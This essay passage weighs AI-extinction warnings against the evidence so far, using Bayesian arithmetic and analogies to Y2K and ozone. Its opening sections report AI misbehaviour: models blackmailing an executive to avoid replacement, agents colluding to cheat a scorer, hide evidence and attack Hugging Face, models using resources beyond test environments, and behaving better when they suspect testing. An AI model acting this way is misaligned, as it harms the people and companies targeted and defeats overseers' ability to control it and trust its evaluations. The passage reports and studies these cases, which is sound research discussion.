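In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave 16 models control of email accounts at fictional companies. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and models from several other companies did so almost as often. Palisade's experiment with o3 and the shutdown script belongs to the same line of research.

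Critics objected that the researchers had contrived these situations. The blackmail scenario gave the model a threat, a secret and few options besides blackmail, and a system trained on human stories might have just continued the story. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared such work to 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. They argued that both groups of researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and too readily saw human intentions in what they observed.

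Anthropic's data gave the objection some support but also complicated it. In one version of the test, Claude blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it had concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it had concluded that it was being tested. One would expect the reverse if the model had merely been playing along with an obvious fiction. Still, no real executive had received a threat, and it was reasonable to doubt that models would behave this way outside a laboratory.

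The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 made that doubt much harder to sustain. OpenAI had isolated the agents in its hacking test from one another, but within a week about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face's real systems.

These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent a total of six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others joined to get solutions to their own tasks. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part.

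Garekar wrote that the hacks of 2026 showed that agents "can conspire to deceive humans". According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigators' findings, many agents did try to hide evidence of cheating because they wrongly expected the scorer to fail them for it, but deceiving people only rarely seemed to be their aim. In one of the worst examples the investigators found, an agent wrote a misleading description of a malicious change to some software.

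Someone who doubts the risk of a takeover can find reassurance in this incident. OpenAI had trained the agents to hack and had put them in a hacking contest, and they were pursuing a better score, not power. People found out and stopped them. But Cotra, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

Hundreds of agents attacked a company because it might help them score better on a test, which fits Bostrom's argument fairly closely. He argued that an AI could be dangerous without hating people or wanting power for its own sake, if it wanted something else and treated other people's property, or their control over it, as a means or an obstacle. But he also expected a dangerous AI to plan around human opposition over a long period, and the investigators found little sign of that. The incident confirms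 that AI systems can disobey together on a large scale, but it does not show that they would try to keep control if people tried to take it back.

The investigation was also narrow. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the full extent of the break-in. Nearly all the data covered 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has since said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The cause of the agents' behaviour remains unclear. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine whether particular training runs taught the agents to behave this way, and whether a developer's planned remedies would address the behaviour.

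Google has had the same problem as OpenAI. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in the first known breakout by a Google model. Hyams thinks such incidents refute the claim that only a foreign rival threatens Americans. He is a former chief executive of the jobs website Indeed and sits on the board of a political fund that supports AI safety rules.

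The best evidence in the other direction comes from Anthropic's newer models. In November 2026 Anthropic reported how often its models used passwords or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security. The more than twelvefold drop between the two versions of Mythos suggests that developers can train much of this behaviour away once they know about it. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

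However, Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. In a separate British government test, an early version considered that possibility in 96% of cases. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse elsewhere, as the blackmail results suggested. Awareness of a test does not always prevent bad behavior, though, since the July agents knew they were in one and cheated anyway. Some of the improvement is probably real, but nobody yet knows how much of it would hold outside tests.

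### The record in December 2026

The table covers only harms that somebody has made public, so it would miss an attack that a company or government had kept secret.

| Warning | Date | Outcome so far | What remains disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 could help people produce fake news, impersonation and spam at scale | February 2019 | No strong evidence of misuse of GPT-2, but later models have served all these purposes | Whether holding the model back achieved anything |
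| AI fakes could destabilise elections | January 2024 | Few important cases in 2024 and heavy use in 2026, with no sign that they decided results | Whether fakes do slower damage to public trust |
| Powerful open-weight models could enable serious misuse | 2023 | No known catastrophe, some use by cyberattackers | Whether stronger open models will change this |
| AI could supply the missing knowledge for a biological attack, without guardrails | July 2023 | No known attack, little help for novices in mid-2025, signs of more since | How much 2026 models help, and whether guardrails prevented harm |
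| AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years | May 2025 | Fewer young people hired in some exposed jobs, no mass unemployment | How much of the fall AI caused |
| AI could make serious cyberattacks much easier | July 2023 and April 2026 | Largely true, with a sharp rise in attacks in autumn 2026 | Whether defenders can keep up |
| AI systems could pursue goals in harmful ways that nobody intended | Since at least 2014 | True in laboratories and, since July 2026, in attacks on real companies | Whether such systems would resist human control, and whether training can reliably prevent it |

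## Can events so far disprove a warning of extinction?

None of the harm AI has done comes close to human extinction, and Trump treats that as a rebuttal to the doomers. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports that he wrote on 21 September 2026 that the people who had said "We'll all be dead in twelve years" from global warming were now saying that AI would kill everyone. How strongly humanity's survival so far counts against the doomers depends on what they predicted.

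A prediction with a date is the easiest to disprove. Anyone who said in 2020 that AI would kill everyone by 2025 was wrong. But few of the best-known doomers gave a date, and most of the dates they did give are still in the future.

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a prediction about what will happen if somebody builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Nobody has, so the lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't disprove it. Similarly, a sign warning that a bridge will collapse under a forty-tonne lorry may be right even if cars have crossed safely for years. An engineer can still show that the sign is wrong by inspecting the steel, and researchers can test the reasons behind the book's warning before anyone builds superintelligence.

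Most people who worry about extinction give a probability. In December 2024, Hinton estimated a 10 to 20% chance within thirty years. Spread evenly, that is less than 1% a year, so even by his estimate, two years without a catastrophe were very likely. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts such numbers with those of John Graunt, who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before they were six. Anyone could check Graunt's figure against the same records, but there can be no such records for human extinction, because it can happen at most once and would leave no one to record it.

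### How much a quiet record should change a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose you start out 10% confident that AI is on a catastrophic path, so that out of 1,000 possible worlds, 100 are on that path and 900 are safe.

Suppose first that the catastrophic path had only a 5% chance of producing a catastrophe by now. Then 5 of the 100 worlds on that path have had one, and 95 have not. None of the 900 safe worlds has had one either, which leaves 995 worlds without a catastrophe, and yours is one of them. Since 95 of those 995 are on the catastrophic path, your estimate of the chance that you are on it should fall from 10% to 95/995, or about 9.5%.

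If the path had an 80% chance of producing a catastrophe by now, only 20 of the 100 worlds on it would have avoided one. Together with the other 900 worlds, that makes 920 without a catastrophe, so your belief that we are on that path should fall to 20/920, or about 2%.

In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given that", the rule is:

P(path | quiet) = P(quiet | path) × P(path) ÷ P(quiet)

The table gives the result for someone who starts at 10% and for someone who starts at 90%.

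| Chance that the path would have produced a catastrophe by now | Belief after a quiet record, starting at 10% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 89.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 82% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 64% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 8% |

A sceptic and a doomer can both apply the rule correctly and still reach different conclusions, because they disagree about what the warnings implied for the years so far. Most doomers belong near the top of the table, based on what they wrote. Yudkowsky expected the world to look fairly normal until a sudden jump, and *AI 2027* has its takeoff in 2027. Sacks's August 2025 post makes sense if the doomers had expected a takeoff by then, which would put them near the bottom.

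The same rule can raise a belief. Suppose something like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had a 60% chance of happening by now on the catastrophic path and a 30% chance on the safe one. Then 60 of the 100 worlds on the catastrophic path and 270 of the 900 on the safe path would have had such an incident, and the belief in catastrophe rises from 10% to about 18%. A sceptic who thinks agents trained to hack would have behaved this way on either path should not change their belief.

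Years without a catastrophe will be stronger evidence against the warning as AI improves. Most versions of the warning imply a high chance of catastrophe within several years of AI taking over most AI research and becoming much better at it than people. If those years passed without anyone losing control of AI, someone who still held the original belief would be ignoring the evidence.

This arithmetic depends on a starting belief, and the 10% is only an example. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability doesn't show how much of it is ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six, depending on the unseen sides. If you guess from the sides you have seen,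 it is one in three.

An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might have strong evidence about everything that matters, with a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe, or hardly any evidence, split in the same proportion. In one of Lohn's examples of the second case, the evidence for catastrophe has a weight of 0.001, the evidence against it 0.003, and ignorance the remaining 0.996. Lohn would have policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is on each side. By that standard, officials who call the danger a hoax need evidence that AI will stay under control, even if the doomers have little evidence of their own.

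### Is the warning testable?

The sceptics' best argument is that a warning isn't a scientific claim if years without a catastrophe can never weaken it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this argument against Yudkowsky and Soares. The three run Mechanize, an AI company, and begin by saying that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They argue that a theory about how AI learns is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence. They don't ask for proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists.

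Yudkowsky and Soares write in the book that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence of what it wants, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that one could say the same of a coworker who brings cookies to the office. He might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

Bayes' rule supports part of this criticism. The belief you hold now has to equal the average of the beliefs you might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each is. If bad behaviour would make you more worried, good behaviour has to make you at least a little less worried. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Claude's blackmail of a fictional executive as the kind of behaviour their theory predicts, so they should count it against the theory when developers train such behaviour away, though only slightly if the models may have noticed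 they were being tested.

One reply is that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the route to it. An amateur who plays the best chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict the program's moves. But people know this about chess because they have watched the program win thousands of games. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can usually also predict where it will be next month, so others can check the calculation before the impact.

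A better reply is that the theory also makes predictions about weaker systems. Today's models have sometimes cheated on their tasks, gotten around restrictions and behaved differently when it seemed nobody was watching, as we would expect if training doesn't reliably give an AI the goals its developers intended.

Some of these predictions came years in advance. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that an AI might pursue its goal in ways its designers never wanted. In 2016, Amodei and five colleagues described "reward hacking" in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so switches off its own camera. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the program that scored them.

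The doomers deserve less credit for the rest of their record. Barnett and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave in a friendly way. The doomers also said little about how often AIs would misbehave or how capable they would be when they did. Bostrom warned that a dangerous AI might cooperate while it was weak and turn on people once it was strong. That may be right, but it means both good and bad behaviour fit the theory, so neither is strong evidence for it.

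The Mechanize founders' theory has problems too. They say the misbehaviour on Yudkowsky and Soares's list is human rather than alien, and note as an illustration that Hitler was a real person. They add that such behaviour is rare, but an AI with ordinary human faults and much more power than any person would offer little reassurance. They also expected the most plausible dangers to be those that current systems already show, including reward hacking, so the break-in eight months later fits their view as well as Yudkowsky's.

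The two sides disagree about something researchers can test. Yudkowsky and Soares think people will get only one try, because methods that work on a weak AI may fail on one that can resist. Barnett and colleagues expect many intermediate stages in which developers can find and fix faults. They compare an AI at one of these stages to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. The one-try argument gets weaker if faults fixed in one model stay fixed in much more capable ones, including when the models have no reason to suspect a test, and stronger if the faults keep coming back in forms that are harder to detect. The sharp fall in rule-breaking between two versions of Anthropic's Mythos model supports the optimists, but it covers only one step.

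In 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The participants spent eight weeks looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100, but they did not find a decisive test. The sceptics ended with a median estimate of 0.12% and the worried group with 20%.

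One of their best tests was whether evaluators would find AI able to copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. Averaged over the possible answers, learning the result would close only about 5% of the gap between typical members of the two groups, though a surprising answer could close more of it. If people looking for a test that would give an answer before 2030 could not find a better one, the events of 2025 and 2026 are unlikely to have settled the matter.

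80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out that the two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects, such as extinction or a large fall in population or well-being, within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Many sceptics therefore reject the idea that the danger is close, and both they and most doomers expected a few quiet years.

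### False alarms

Predictions of doom have a long history of failing, which is a fair reason to give the next one a low probability to start with. However, Trump's example is garbled.

The "twelve years" come from a 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. According to Scientific American, the report concluded that the world had about twelve years to make radical cuts in emissions if it wanted to limit warming to 1.5°C. Missing that target would make the damage worse, but the report did not predict that everyone would die. The twelve years also don't end until 2030, so even the garbled prediction that everyone would die by then hasn't failed yet.

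Some campaigners did turn the figure into a deadline for disaster. Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist and IPCC author, objected in *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (2019): "Please stop saying something globally bad is going to happen in 2030." Trump's comparison is a useful warning against treating the scenario in *AI 2027* as a deadline. But it is little evidence about the danger itself, because a campaigner's exaggeration doesn't make the underlying research wrong.

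The argument from past alarms is strongest when the new warning comes from the same people as the failed ones, or rests on the same sort of evidence. Trump says it comes from the same people, but Hinton, Amodei and Altman are known for building AI, not for predicting climate disaster.

Every past warning of human extinction was either wrong or about a danger that was averted, since otherwise nobody would be here to discuss it. A fairer comparison would include warnings of disasters that people could survive, some of which came true. For example, epidemiologists warned of a pandemic for years before Covid-19.

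### Disasters that people may have averted

A warning can look like a false alarm if it leads to good safety rules and nothing goes wrong. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, six members of the worried group lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to the risk.

People still argue about whether preparations prevented a disaster from the year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent about $300 billion on preparations, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, and little went wrong. The director of the UN-backed International Y2K Cooperation Center said that millions of workers had "averted that crisis", as USINFO (2000) reported.

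The economist John Quiggin disagreed, concluding in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money was wasted or at least misdirected. His best evidence, in *An echo of Y2K* (2009), is that many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, well before they had finished their repairs, and none had serious problems. Countries that had done little to prepare also had few failures, which the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem called "somewhat surprising" in *Y2K Aftermath*.

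In defense of the spending, the CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that developing countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. Robert Bennett, the Utah Republican who chaired the Senate committee, said that many people abroad had been too embarrassed to report their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. The bug was real and programmers fixed many faults, but Quiggin's evidence suggests that the world could have spent much less.

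The ozone layer is a clearer case of a disaster averted. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the gases. The amount of these gases in the atmosphere has since fallen, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

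Scientists could confirm the ozone warning because they could measure each step between the gases and the damage. AI researchers can measure some early steps, such as cheating and hacking by AI systems, but not whether a superintelligent system would escape control. The ozone layer also thinned slowly enough for governments to react, and industry found substitutes for the gases.

Y2K is more useful for showing how to tell an averted disaster from a false alarm. Quiggin compared people who had prepared with people who had not. Researchers can make the same kind of comparison for lesser AI harms, for example by studying how criminals use models with and without safeguards, but not for extinction, because one careless developer might endanger everyone, including careful developers.

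Y2K also resembles the AI debate in a way that favours the sceptics. Quiggin complained that the case for spending rested on anecdotes and on reports from consultants with "an obvious axe to grind". *Y2K* adds that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on how bad the problem was, whereas climate change had decades of it. The evidence on AI falls between the two. Researchers have published a great deal about how models misbehave, but much of it comes from companies that sell the models, and little of it can show what a superintelligence would do.

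### The same test for the race argument

Trump dismissed the danger of AI in a post that also said AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" The claim about winning, like the warning of extinction, is a prediction about something that hasn't happened. If people who warn of extinction have to say what evidence would change their minds, so should people who warn about losing to China.

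James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, doubts that anyone can say who is ahead in the AI race. He writes that there are so many statistics, and so little agreement on which matter, that a careful selection can support any story. He also recalls periodic claims during the Cold War that the United States was falling behind the Soviet Union. The most famous, the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, was a false alarm, as the United States was in fact ahead.

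Officials and their allies have argued against slowing down both when the American lead looked small and when it looked large. When Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July 2026, that seemed to show the United States needed to hurry. Two months later, Trump said the country was ahead "by a lot" and should not give up its lead. If a shrinking gap and a growing one both count in favor of the argument, no change in the gap can count against it, which is the same fault the Mechanize founders found in Yudkowsky and Soares.

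The winner-take-all claim can be tested in the same way as the idea of a runaway AI, by seeing whether the leader pulls away and stays ahead once AI does most of its research. The claim would also be weakened if a large lead in models brought little military or commercial power. American companies were still overtaking one another in late 2026, which is weak evidence against the claim, but China's best models fell further behind over the year, which slightly supports it.

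Sacks argued that closely matched models refuted the idea of one AI leaving the rest behind. If he was right, they also refuted the main reason to think that the first country to reach superintelligence wins everything. He can still want American companies to win customers, but a country can recover from losing customers for a few months.

The claim that slowing down would lose the race is easier to test, because American companies had several short delays in 2026, including the government's ban on two Anthropic models and OpenAI's pause in training. Chinese models still fell further behind on Artificial Analysis's index. This is good evidence that a short delay doesn't necessarily give China the lead, but weak evidence about the effect of a year's delay, which would be longer than most estimates of the American lead.

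### What it costs to be wrong

If governments act on false warnings, people wait longer for new medicines and economic growth. The United States might also lose ground to China, and officials might gain powers over technology that they are slow to give back. If governments ignore true warnings, everyone could die. A low probability of extinction can therefore justify a precaution with serious drawbacks, as long as the precaution works.

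Suppose a one-year slowdown would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. Suppose it would also delay medical advances that would have prevented 1.2 million deaths that year, or 2% of the world's roughly 60 million. If we count an existential catastrophe as the death of all of the world's about eight billion people, the estimates from the 2023 study give these results.

| Estimated risk | Expected lives saved by the slowdown | Lives lost to the delay |
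|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (median sceptic) | about 1 million | 1.2 million |
| 1% | 8 million | 1.2 million |
| 20% (median of the worried group) | 160 million | 1.2 million |

The slowdown would do as much good as harm at an extinction risk of 0.15%, only slightly above the sceptics' median. The figures for AI's benefits and the slowdown's effect on the risk are invented, and different ones would change this threshold a lot. If AI could prevent a fifth of all deaths, for example, the threshold would rise to 1.5%. A slowdown that let a less careful developer take the lead might increase the risk. But the example shows why someone can think extinction very unlikely and still support precautions. One of the sceptics in the study wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

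This reasoning has a well-known weakness. If the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny and poorly supported probability seems to justify almost any sacrifice, and anyone can invent a disaster. The sceptics are therefore right to ask for evidence of the danger, however large the possible loss. Officials who treat a Chinese victory as an almost unlimited loss, and conclude that no safety rule is worth the risk, should have to provide evidence too.

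Whether people can correct a mistake also matters. Trump wrote in his September post that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies "will rein things in if we have to". That approach suits fraud and most cyberattacks, where the authorities can punish the offender and companies can repair the damage. It would come too late for a system that nobody could shut down. A pause is easier to reverse, since developers can start again if the danger turns out to be small. Supporters of the race reply that a lost lead could also be permanent, but that is true only if the race is winner-take-all.
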